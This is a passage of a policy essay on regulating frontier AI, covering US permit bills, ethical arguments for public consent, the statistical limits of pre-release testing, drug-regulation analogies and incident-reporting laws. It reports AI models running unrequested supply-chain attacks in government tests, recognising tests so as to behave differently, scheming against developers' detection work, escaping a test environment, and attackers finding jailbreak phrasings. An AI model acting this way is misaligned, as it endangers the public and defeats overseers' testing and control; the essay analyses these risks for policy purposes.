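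Running the tests is comparatively cheap. Khan expects the main costs to be secure computing facilities and experts who could earn far more in industry. If CAISI has too few of either, useful models will be delayed needlessly or, if the law provides for automatic release, dangerous ones will be released unexamined. As an example of delay, Sexton cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026, after people in Europe and Asia had used it for years.

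Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, few enough for the government to test their models itself without building an industry of private assessors. If those five split a $100 million annual budget through fees, each would pay $20 million, less than 1% of the costs of a company that spends $3 billion a year on AI. Drug companies already pay fees towards the FDA's reviews.

The two bills in Congress would give the work to agencies with more experience handling secrets. The NSA has secure computers and staff with security clearances, and the Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Both would still have to compete with the industry for AI specialists, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill provides no money for this.

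### The bills after the November elections

Gottheimer introduced his bill a week after the 3 November elections, when the outgoing Congress had less than two months left. It went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence, and had apparently gone no further by mid-November. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025 and was still there in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

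Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to introduce them again. Gottheimer seems to expect this. On 17 November he listed national security, critical infrastructure and accountability for rogue AI agents among the subjects for the next Congress, and said that lawmakers could deal with some of the security issues "off the bat", MeriTalk reported.

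## The case for requiring the public's consent

When an agency approves a model, a few officials accept a risk on behalf of millions of people, most of whom will never hear about the decision. Supporters of a consent requirement think the agency should first have to get the agreement of those people or their representatives. They argue that releasing a model endangers some people who neither use it nor gain from it. In their view, anyone who imposes a serious risk on others owes them a justification they could accept, and approval by experts does not provide one.

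### Who bears the risk and who decides

In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) begins by asking who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who decides on it. A mountaineer who climbs for pleasure has all three roles. But suppose a criminal uses a frontier model to shut down the computers of a hospital in Peru. A patient there who has never used the model only bears the risk, while the developer in California makes the decision and earns the revenue. The developer's customers may consent to AI by using it, but the patient has not consented in this way.

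Risk analysts usually justify a risk by showing that the total benefits exceed the total harms. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Hansson uses a gas leak in a factory to show that this leaves out fairness. The manager can either send in a repairman, who will stop the leak but has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion, or let the gas out, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. On average, the first choice kills 0.9 people and the second kills ten, so the manager should send in the repairman if only totals matter. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse to do so because it would be unfair to the repairman. The FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits with catastrophic risk also leaves out fairness.

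Hansson starts instead from a right not to have other people put one's health or property at risk. The right can't be absolute. If every risk had to bring a greater benefit to the person who bears it, nobody could drive, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's journey. Hansson lets people trade risks. The pedestrian puts up with the risk from other people's cars and may impose the same risk on them by driving. She may also live near a factory whose products she never buys, while other people live near the one that makes the things she does buy. But under such a system, a lower class could do all the dangerous work and be barely better off than it would be alone, while an upper class is protected. Hansson's final rule therefore requires the whole system of risks to benefit each person and to give her a fair share of the advantages.

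Under this rule, the developer would have to justify the model to the Peruvian patient, and it would not be enough to say that the world as a whole gains. The developer might point out that her hospital can use the same model to find and repair its own flaws, but it couldn't give that answer if only selected companies got the model early.

But the rule doesn't require anyone to ask the patient, so an official could try to work out what she would accept. Philosophers who have made similar attempts disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on risk explains that John Rawls imagined people choosing a society's rules without knowing their own place in it. He argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible. John Harsanyi assumed that they would have an equal chance of being anyone, and concluded that they would choose the rules with the best average outcome.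 Rawls's people might well reject a model with a small chance of causing a catastrophe, while Harsanyi's might accept it for the sake of better medicine.

*The Luckless and the Doomed* (Holm, 2018) also examines a dispute about whether to judge the justification for a risk before or after the outcome is known. Suppose a model gives everyone on Earth a one-in-a-million chance of dying. Beforehand, each person might accept such a small risk in exchange for the benefits. Afterwards, about 8,000 people are dead, and it is much harder to find a justification they could have accepted.

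Experts can't settle these disagreements by running more tests. They can estimate the chance that a model will help with an attack, but they have no special authority on whether the risk is worth taking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that one patient who knows little about medicine can veto a treatment that many experts favour.

This last step of the argument is the weakest. It applies well to a developer's own scientists or an auditor the developer has hired, but less well to an agency that an elected legislature has created and instructed, because that agency has some democratic authority as well as expertise.

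### Releasing a technology as an experiment

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, bases a similar conclusion on how little people know about a new technology when it is released. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its risks and benefits. Google Glass was experimental in this sense, unlike a new bridge of a familiar design. Nuclear power is a mixed case, because engineers have run reactors for decades but have hardly begun to store waste that must stay safe for up to 10,000 years.

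Better predictions are of limited help. Van de Poel cites David Collingridge's "control dilemma", in which a technology is easy to change early on, but nobody yet knows what it will do. By the time the effects are clear, society may depend on it too much to change it. Van de Poel proposes introducing the technology gradually and learning from what happens. But this means that companies and governments are experimenting on the public, and medical researchers must meet strict conditions before experimenting on people.

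The best-known of these conditions is informed consent, but van de Poel thinks it doesn't carry over to new technologies. It is hard to identify everyone a new technology might affect, and even if they could all be found, each would have a veto, however large the benefits to everyone else. The information they would need may also not exist yet. An engineering ethics textbook by Martin and Schinzinger proposed that a representative group could consent on behalf of people with similar interests and exposure. Van de Poel points out that they don't say whether the group must be unanimous. Requiring unanimity is probably too strict, but it is doubtful whether a majority's approval would still be informed consent.

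He therefore started from three sets of rules for research on human beings: the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American "Common Rule". He sorted their articles by the moral principle behind each and rewrote them for technology, which gave him sixteen conditions. Seven limit harm. Whoever introduces the technology should first learn what they can by other reasonable means, then scale up slowly, monitor the results and be able to stop. Two others require a reasonable prospect of social benefit and a clear division of responsibilities.

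Four more conditions take the place of individual consent. People should know about the experiment and be able to influence it and withdraw from it, and "democratically legitimized bodies" should approve it. A majority might still approve something that sacrifices a few people, so the last three conditions require that vulnerable groups be protected, that risks and benefits be distributed fairly, and that harm be reversible or, failing that, compensated.

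A developer that runs a model on its own servers can meet several of these conditions by widening access in steps, as OpenAI did with Astra, but one that publishes a model's weights can't stop the experiment. In both cases, people who stop using a chatbot are still exposed to attackers who use one, so they can't fully withdraw. Van de Poel says that strong moral reasons can override any of his conditions, so failing to meet the withdrawal condition doesn't by itself rule out a release. It does make approval by a democratic body more important, but he doesn't say which body that should be when the risk crosses borders.

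### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known public demand for something like consent is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, launched on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad agreement among scientists that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

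The signatories had little else in common. The Future of Life Institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Evangelical leaders and a papal adviser on AI also signed. The institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on launch day, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported more than 50,000.

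The statement does not specify what would count as buy-in, who would measure it or which public it means. In HITRECORD's *Why would you want to build an AI that's smarter than humans?*, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who signed the statement, took buy-in to mean that "the public actually wants it". Bengio asked only that the public have "a much stronger say". Signatories also disagreed about the prohibition. One, writing in Asia Times, called the statement an "unequivocal call for a global ban", while Russell said it was not a ban in the usual sense, just a requirement for adequate safety measures.

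Max Tegmark, the institute's president, gave the most concrete version in a debate with Dean Ball, the co-author of the proposal to regulate companies instead of models. In the transcript, Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Tegmark says the law would not need to define superintelligence. Companies would have to convince independent experts that a powerful system's harms were small enough, as drug companies do. His sketch requires government approval but includes no separate step for public consent.

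Before Tegmark gave this sketch, Ball had warned in his opening statement that a ban on superintelligence would in practice mean letting OpenAI release GPT-6 and forbidding GPT-7. He also argued that nobody can find out whether such a system is safe without building at least large parts of it, so a ban would have to exempt some approved group, which would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement calling for a ban, defends its vagueness in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He thinks it was meant to show how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence, and that detailed policies can come later. Tegmark similarly argued that people were right to want to ban child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of a petition, but a legislator who wanted to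 put "buy-in" into law would still have to define it.

### Four ways to read the demand

Requiring public consent could mean that each person must agree, that the affected community must vote for the release, that elected representatives must authorise it, or that the developer or regulator must consult the public and respond to its views. If a new model is very good at finding flaws in software that hospitals in every country use, its misuse could hurt people anywhere.

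If everyone at risk had to agree, a frontier model would never be released. Even if 99.99% of the world's eight billion people said yes, 800,000 would say no, and a single refusal would be enough to block the release. Hansson (2006), in *Informed Consent Out of Context*, argues that informed consent is the wrong concept for decisions that affect people collectively. Informed consent still makes sense for risks a person can take alone, such as letting an AI agent use her bank account.

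A community vote would need only a majority. This could work if the risk had a clear boundary, as when a town decides whether to allow delivery robots on its pavements. But the hospital model puts the whole world at risk, and no one can hold a worldwide vote. A vote in the United States alone would leave the decision to about 4% of the people at risk. A worldwide vote could also be unfair, since countries with well-protected hospitals could outvote those without them.

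Elected representatives could authorise the release without any new kind of election. A legislature could decide how much risk is acceptable and for what benefits, and leave an agency to judge whether each model meets that standard. This would leave the political part of the decision to people voters can remove, whereas the FRONTIER Act gives much of it to a private auditor. But Congress answers only to American voters. Peru's congress could keep the model off the Peruvian market, though that wouldn't protect a Peruvian hospital from an attacker in another country. Governments would have to agree with one another on terms for a risk of this kind.

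The weakest reading of a consent requirement is a duty to consult. The developer or regulator would publish its plan, invite objections and give written reasons for rejecting any of them. For example, a group of Peruvian hospitals could explain that they need three months to repair their software, and the regulator might delay the general release, give them the model early or refuse. Consultation gives the public a chance to comment but doesn't require their consent. Unlike a vote, though, it doesn't need an electoral roll, so foreigners can take part.

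For a model with worldwide effects, authorisation by representatives is probably the strongest form of public consent that anyone could put into practice. Adding consultation would be useful, mainly for people those representatives don't represent.

### Would anything be allowed?

Critics object that a strict consent requirement would forbid almost everything, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of paralysis. Driving puts everyone nearby at slight risk, and heating a house with coal pollutes the neighbours' air. If everyone affected had a veto, Hansson writes, the result would be "a society of stalemates".

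One solution is to require consent only above some level of risk, but it is hard to say what that level should be. Robert Nozick pointed out that if stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, there is no obvious reason to ignore a small risk of a much greater harm. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, concludes that a right against risk seems untenable unless someone can adequately explain the threshold.

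Only the first of the four readings gives each person a veto, so supporters of the others can accept this objection. They can also reply that drivers impose similar risks on one another, while the few companies that release frontier models face no comparable risk from most of the people they endanger. Those people may benefit in other ways, such as through cheaper medicine, so the reply applies most strongly to people who gain little from AI.

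Another option is to allow risky activities but make whoever runs them pay for the harm. The philosopher Endörfer sees compensation as a likely compromise when banning a highly beneficial activity would sacrifice too much. Compensation, like liability, fails when the harm is death. Hayenhjelm, in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, proposes a stricter limit, under which it is wrong to risk more harm than anyone could realistically repair. This limit would distinguish a model that gives bad tax advice from one that could help start an epidemic. But a road death is also irreparable, so a legislature would still have to decide how likely such a harm must be before requiring consent.

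### The risks of refusing

If the public refused the hospital model, flaws in hospital software would go unrepaired, as they would during a long official review. Hansson notes that when every option carries some risk, a right to refuse risks doesn't determine which option to choose. Ball similarly objects that strict rules would "stave off a lot of wonderful possibilities".

Supporters of consent sometimes reply that the developer creates the risk of misuse, whereas nobody creates the risk of going without the model. That is true when a developer decides on its own not to release the model. It is less convincing when a government bars a hospital from using a tool that would protect it, because the government has made the patients less safe.

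A more persuasive argument is that the people who bear the risks of both releasing a model and refusing it should choose between them. People asked to approve a hospital model, for example, should therefore also hear what they could lose by refusing it. They can usually change their minds after a refusal, but nobody can recall published weights. The harm from waiting also depends on what other countries do. If one country refuses a model and a company elsewhere releases something similar, people in the first country may face most of the risk without the benefits. A refusal is therefore more useful if other countries join it.

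### Haven't voters already agreed?

Truthdig's opinion piece *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* complains that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked the public whether it wanted their chatbots. Opponents reply that asking the public is the job of elected legislatures, and that voters who want permits for frontier models can elect people who will require them. Ball told Robert Wiblin in an interview that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to an impulse from the people.

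This argument is a good reason not to hold a referendum on every model, but a weaker reason to think Americans have already consented. Congress has neither passed any of the federal permit bills nor voted to let developers release whatever they like. The voluntary framework of August 2026 is secret, so voters can't react to its terms. Relying on voters to react after a mistake also works best when the first mistake is small enough to survive.

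If Congress passed a law setting terms for developers to release dangerous models, the law would provide the third kind of consent, at least for Americans. Opponents who trust legislatures to speak for the public would have little reason to object in principle, though they might still think the law unwise.

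## Whether tests before release can show that a model is safe enough

A law that requires approval or consent depends on whether someone can tell, before release, how dangerous a model is. Opponents of such laws doubt that anyone can. Tests can often show that a model is too dangerous to release, but they are much worse at showing that it is safe.

### What a test can establish

Breaking into a well-defended test network shows that a model is capable of it, but a failed attempt shows only that the model did not succeed with the instructions, tools and time the evaluators gave it. Another team might get further with the same model by building better software around it.

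A test can also miss dangerous behaviour if evaluators run it too few times. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in simulated networks with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, without being asked, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victim through software the victim relies on, against systems outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Evaluators who ran GPT-5.6 Sol only ten times would have had a slightly better than even chance of missing this behaviour.

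Some tests have become too easy to measure the most capable models. METR rates models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, based on how long those tasks take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached "at least 16 hours". If a regulator wanted to hold back any model that could do a week's work unaided, it couldn't use this test to determine whether Mythos Preview could do so.

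Even after a good test, someone has to decide how much danger is too much. Developers publish their test results and conclusions in system cards. In its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic may well be right, but it was judging a model it wanted to sell.

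A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so evaluators could miss dangerous abilities. Car regulators had a similar problem with Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced emissions only during it. Researchers exposed this by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model might learn to behave well in tests without anyone intending it. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, but the equivalent of measuring exhaust on the road is to monitor the model after people have started using it.

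### How much a clean record proves

If evaluators ask a model for help with an attack *n* times and it refuses every time, they can say with 95% confidence that its true chance of complying on any one occasion is no higher than about 3/*n*, provided the trials are independent. To derive this, let *p* be that true chance. The chance of *n* refusals in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set this at 5% to find the highest *p* still reasonably compatible with the results. Solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

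After a million trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is three in a million. If people then use the model 1.2 billion times, the true number of failures may be zero, but the evaluators can't rule out 3,600. To lower the limit to one expected failure, they would need 3.6 billion trials without a failure, three times the number of uses they were trying to predict.

How serious 3,600 failures are depends on the kind of failure. If the model swears at 3,600 customers, the developer can apologise, but if it gives 3,600 people working instructions for growing a dangerous virus, one of them may be enough to start an outbreak.

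Some aviation safety standards are too strict to confirm by testing alone. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives the example of flight control, where the probability of failure must be no more than one in a billion per hour of operation. To show this by testing alone, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Engineers instead analyse how each function of the aircraft could fail, and document how the software meets each requirement. These methods still can't make up for a bad requirement. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the software that repeatedly pushed the nose down was largely doing what its designers had specified.

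Nobody can prove that a frontier model, whose behaviour comes from training, is safe. Researchers have proved exact properties of some small neural networks, including one for avoiding mid-air collisions, but Levy and Perl report that the method becomes impractical beyond a few thousand neurons.

One proposal is to certify AI systems statistically. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. A tester would then run the system on random variations of its inputs and calculate an upper limit on its failure rate, without needing access to its internals. A public body would therefore decide how much risk is acceptable, rather than a private auditor as in the FRONTIER Act.

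Levy and Perl demonstrate their method on an automatic braking system for cars, which has a narrow job. The method is harder to apply to language models. It relies on an assumption about how the system's scores are distributed, which they acknowledge doesn't always hold, for example when a language model reads text with random typing errors. They also cite a finding that small changes in wording made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time. Evaluators who test a model with one set of wordings may therefore learn little about how it would respond to another.

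### Attackers do not choose at random

The 3/*n* rule assumes that later uses are like the tests, so that the failure rate stays the same. Levy and Perl's method also treats failures as random accidents and leaves out deliberate attacks. But many of the worst harms from a frontier model would come from people trying to make it fail.

Suppose one phrasing in a million gets past a model's safeguards. If users chose phrasings at random, the model would fail once in a million uses. But an attacker who finds that phrasing can use it every time and post it online. Anyone who learned how to bypass Fable 5's safeguards could do the same. For people who know the phrasing, the failure rate is close to 100%, even though the model hasn't changed.

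An attacker who keeps trying can find failures that are too rare for evaluators to detect easily. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, an attacker needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A program can make that many attempts in an afternoon, unless the developer notices and blocks the account. Attackers can also keep trying for as long as the model stays available, while evaluators may have a few weeks before release.

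Developers try to deal with this by hiring people to attack their models before release, a practice called red-teaming. Red-teamers can find weaknesses that random testing would miss. If they find none, the result shows that people with a certain level of skill failed in the time they had, but it doesn't give a failure rate. A regulator could use this kind of evidence by requiring, for example, that three expert teams each spend six weeks trying to break the safeguards. It would then know roughly how much effort the safeguards can withstand, though a more skilled attacker might get through.

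### Permission to run the test

Drug regulators also approve products without knowing how common the rarest side effects are. Because of this, they limit how many people can take a drug while its maker is still learning about it.

In the United States, a company must apply to the FDA before it gives a new drug to people. It submits laboratory and animal results with a plan for the trial, and the agency has 30 days to put the trial on hold. The first phase usually involves 20 to 80 people, the second no more than several hundred, and the third up to several thousand. If the drug damages the liver of one patient in ten, a first phase with 50 people will almost certainly reveal it, but about five of them will be injured.

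Stix and colleagues describe similar American controls on tests of other dangerous products. The table sets them beside the rules for drugs.

| Activity | What comes first | How the rules limit the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Trying a new drug on people | Laboratory and animal results and a trial plan, which the FDA can put on hold | More people take part in each later phase |
| Test-flying a new aircraft | An experimental certificate, for which the FAA can demand any information it needs to protect the public | The aircraft flies only for the stated purpose and in a designated area, normally away from dense population |
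| Running a test reactor | A safety analysis before construction and another before operation, with a plan for physical security | Operators take safety tests, report incidents and accept inspections |
| Test-marketing a new chemical | Evidence that the trial poses no unreasonable risk to health or the environment | The application states the maximum quantity, number of customers and number of people exposed |
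| Testing a new pesticide before sale | Results of earlier tests on its toxicity and effects on the environment | The permit covers testing; sale needs a separate registration |

A company can research small quantities of a new chemical without permission. It only has to assess the health risks and warn anyone who may come into contact with the chemical. The authorities become involved when the company wants to make more of it or let customers try it.

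Widening access to an AI model in steps would work on the same principle. If a model fails three times in a million uses, a first stage limited to 10 million uses should produce about 30 failures. That is probably enough to catch the problem before the other 1.19 billion uses, provided that somebody recognises the failures and the developer can still withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the model's weights can no longer limit access in this way.

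Staged release is less informative about deliberate misuse. The first users are usually vetted companies, which are unlikely to use the model for crime. They may report bugs, accidents and strange behaviour, but if they go a month without incident, the developer still learns little about what criminals would do. It would still need red-teamers, and it would have to monitor use closely when it opened the model to unvetted users.

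Tests can't prove that a model lacks dangerous abilities, so they are weakest as grounds for a single decision that declares it safe for everyone. A regulator can more easily justify permitting release in stages, because a clean record at one stage is decent evidence that a slightly larger release would be safe. It can also justify refusing a model that has already shown a dangerous ability, since this requires evidence only that the ability exists.

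### Models that never reach the gate

All the rules in the table apply while the maker is still testing its product. A rule that took effect only when a developer released a model would not cover this period. Under an equivalent aviation law, a manufacturer could fly an untested airliner over Chicago if it carried no paying passengers.

Internal deployment may be riskier than release in some respects. Stix and colleagues point out that a model inside the company may have fewer safeguards than the public version, and that staff may give it access to valuable systems and use it to help build the next model. They worry particularly about "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming model that did much of the company's research could interfere with the work meant to detect scheming. Evidence that this will happen is still limited, but a review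 at release would come too late to prevent it.

Outsiders can also be at risk, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. People who live near a test reactor are in a similar position, which is one reason its operator needs a licence even though it doesn't sell electricity.

Stix and colleagues argue that existing law may already cover AI systems that a developer uses only internally. The EU AI Act excludes research and testing only until a developer places a system on the market or "puts it into service", which the Act defines to include supplying a system for one's own use. They therefore read the exclusion as ending once staff start using a system in their work. A passage in the Act's introduction seems to exempt systems whose only purpose is research, but they reply that introductory passages can't override the articles of an EU law. They call their reading theoretical, and a developer would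 contest it.

Requiring permission for every internal use would be impractical, because developers save many versions of a model during training and engineers have to run them to find out whether they work. Stix and colleagues would apply the strictest precautions only to highly advanced systems, and only once a system reached a danger level set beforehand. An internal team would then test the system, and a separate board, ideally of independent experts, would decide who could use it and for what.

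The proposal for internal use draws on the rules for test-marketing chemicals, which limit how many people can receive or be exposed to a substance. The number of employees using an AI agent probably matters less than what the agent can reach. Ten engineers could do more damage with an agent connected to the internet than a thousand could with one confined to an isolated computer. The FAA's designated flight area is therefore a better comparison. A permit for internal deployment could list the networks an agent may enter and require new permission before the company adds another.

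### What drug trials miss

Medicine is the best place to see what happens after a regulator approves products on limited evidence. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 71 of them (32%) had a new safety problem serious enough to lead to an FDA safety communication, an added boxed warning on the label, or withdrawal from the market. For half of these 71, the first of these actions came within 4.2 years of approval.

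The 3/*n* rule helps to explain why. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. A trial of 1,000 people has more than a one-in-three chance of missing a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, about 1,000 of them will have that side effect. A six-month trial also can't reveal harm that takes two years to develop.

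Only three of the 123 safety events that Downing and colleagues counted were withdrawals. The others were 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications, which let doctors keep using a drug more carefully. These figures therefore don't mean that a third of the approvals were mistakes. A review may be working well even if it misses problems in many products, as long as few of them have to be withdrawn.

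Other regulators have a similar record. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* examined 185 medicines approved in Europe over the same ten years. By April 2013, 53 of them (29%) had been the subject of a safety communication to doctors or a withdrawal in at least one of four countries. Only 17 of the 53 had been the subject of a communication from all four national regulators. The French regulator had issued one for 50 medicines and the Spanish for 21, so the number of problems on record depends partly on the regulator.

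Regulators who accept weaker evidence tend to have more to correct later. Downing and colleagues found that safety events were 2.2 times as frequent among drugs that had received accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a treatment for a serious disease on early signs of benefit, as among other drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* later found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020 had needed some safety action. That figure isn't comparable with the 32% because it includes milder label warnings. Only two of the drugs left the market for safety reasons. Many cancer patients would reasonably accept this risk to get a treatment sooner.

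A regulator of frontier models would have less time than a drug regulator to correct its mistakes, because after 4.2 years a developer would have replaced the model many times. But a popular model may handle more requests in a day than a drug has patients in a decade, so common failures should appear much sooner, though rare ones that depend on a skilled attacker might not appear until an attack happens.

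### Approvals just before a deadline

Since 1992 the FDA has collected fees from drug companies in return for promising faster decisions. By 2008 it aimed to decide on 90% of applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. Average review times had fallen from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

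In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before these deadlines had more safety problems later, with 14% withdrawn or given a serious new warning, compared with 3% of the others. The FDA replied that it couldn't reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that Douglas Throckmorton, a senior FDA official, said the vast majority of new drugs were approved at or just before the deadline.

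Carpenter published a correction that July. He admitted leaving out "four or five" boxed warnings, but said the FDA's own records had missed many as well. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the revised figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others, which reduced a nearly fivefold difference to a threefold one. That is about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few errors could change the result substantially. The two sides also seem to have classified drugs differently, since 88 out of 314 is far from a vast majority.

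A later analysis, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), is more convincing. It first showed that deadlines affected when officials made decisions. For priority drugs still under review, the approval rate in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, was eight times the rate in the fourth, and it dropped steeply after the deadline. The 2012 paper then examined 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had about 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning and about 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal.

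Reviewers may take longer over doubtful drugs, which would then cause more safety problems with or without a deadline. Downing and colleagues' results fit this explanation to some extent, because drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate of safety events. But Carpenter and colleagues allowed for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience, and got similar results when they compared the drugs with others approved after equally long reviews before the deadlines existed. Downing and colleagues, a separate team, found that drugs approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of safety events of other drugs, though the two studies probably shared some drugs. On balance, the deadlines probably did some harm, though nobody knows how much.

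Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from the last stage of a review, when officials settle the warnings on the label and the plan for managing risks. They suggest an agency might rush because everyone can see a missed deadline, which could cost the FDA tens of millions of dollars in fees, while a bad decision may take years to come to light. But they accept that deadlines could do more good than harm if patients get useful drugs much sooner.

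Under the Gottheimer bill, a developer could release its model if the reviewer missed a deadline. That would put the reviewer under more pressure than the FDA, because a drug stays off the market when the FDA misses a deadline. A safer rule would let the developer move only to the next stage of access when the deadline passes, so a slow review would delay the general release without keeping the model from everyone.

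## Whether developers report what goes wrong

Regulators learn about side effects that drug trials miss from reports by doctors and companies. A regulator of frontier models would also depend on reports, and would need them sooner, because some models have done damage while their developers were still testing them. Apparently, nobody had a legal duty to report most of the incidents that became known in 2026.

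### What the laws count as an incident

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The statute, which CounselStack reproduces, lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
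- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

All of these except deception require actual harm. Suppose an agent escapes from a developer's test environment and spends a week inside a hospital's network, where it could change patients' drug doses. Engineers remove it before it changes any. The developer does not have to report the loss of control, because the agent injured nobody.

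SB 53 also has a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger to life, but the reporting clause, also on CounselStack, applies it only to a *critical safety incident* that poses such a danger. The escape isn't one, so the deadline doesn't cover the hospital. The developer would have to report the escape only if the agent had also used deception of the kind the law describes.

Safety engineers call an event like this a near miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents as events that "did or could have caused harm", which includes near misses. A reporting system for catastrophes especially needs near-miss reports, because without them it would collect almost no data until the first catastrophe.

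California ordinarily requires a developer to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. The report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, but it does not have to explain the cause. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a developer that monitors its agents badly will discover and report few incidents.

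SB 53's whistleblower rules use a slightly wider definition. According to Public.law's *Labor Code section 1107*, a theft of weights also counts if it leads only to property damage or loss. An employee who manages that risk can therefore qualify for special protection, although the company would not have to report the theft.

New York's RAISE Act adopts California's four kinds of incident but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Under the final text from the New York State Senate, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't postpone its report by waiting for its lawyers to reach a formal conclusion. The act was not yet in force in 2026, so it covered none of that year's events.

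The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting an incident according to the kind of harm. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, list two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must also analyse the root cause and describe the chain of events. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them.

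The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, takes California's definition and removes the references to death and injury. Any loss of control of a frontier model or unauthorised access to its weights would count. The developer would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, and could pay up to $1 million for each day it was late. The bill would cover the agent in the hospital, but it doesn't define "loss of control", which could mean anything from an agent that attacks another company to one that deletes a file after an engineer told it not to.

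| Rule | Usual deadline | Loss of control without injury | Theft of weights without injury | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | 15 days from discovery | Only if it meets the deception test | Not reportable as theft | Optional amendment |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Only if it meets the deception test | Not reportable as theft | Optional amendment |
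| EU code (for signatories) | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Only if it causes a listed harm, such as a serious cyber breach | Reportable within 5 days | Updates every four weeks; final report with root cause |
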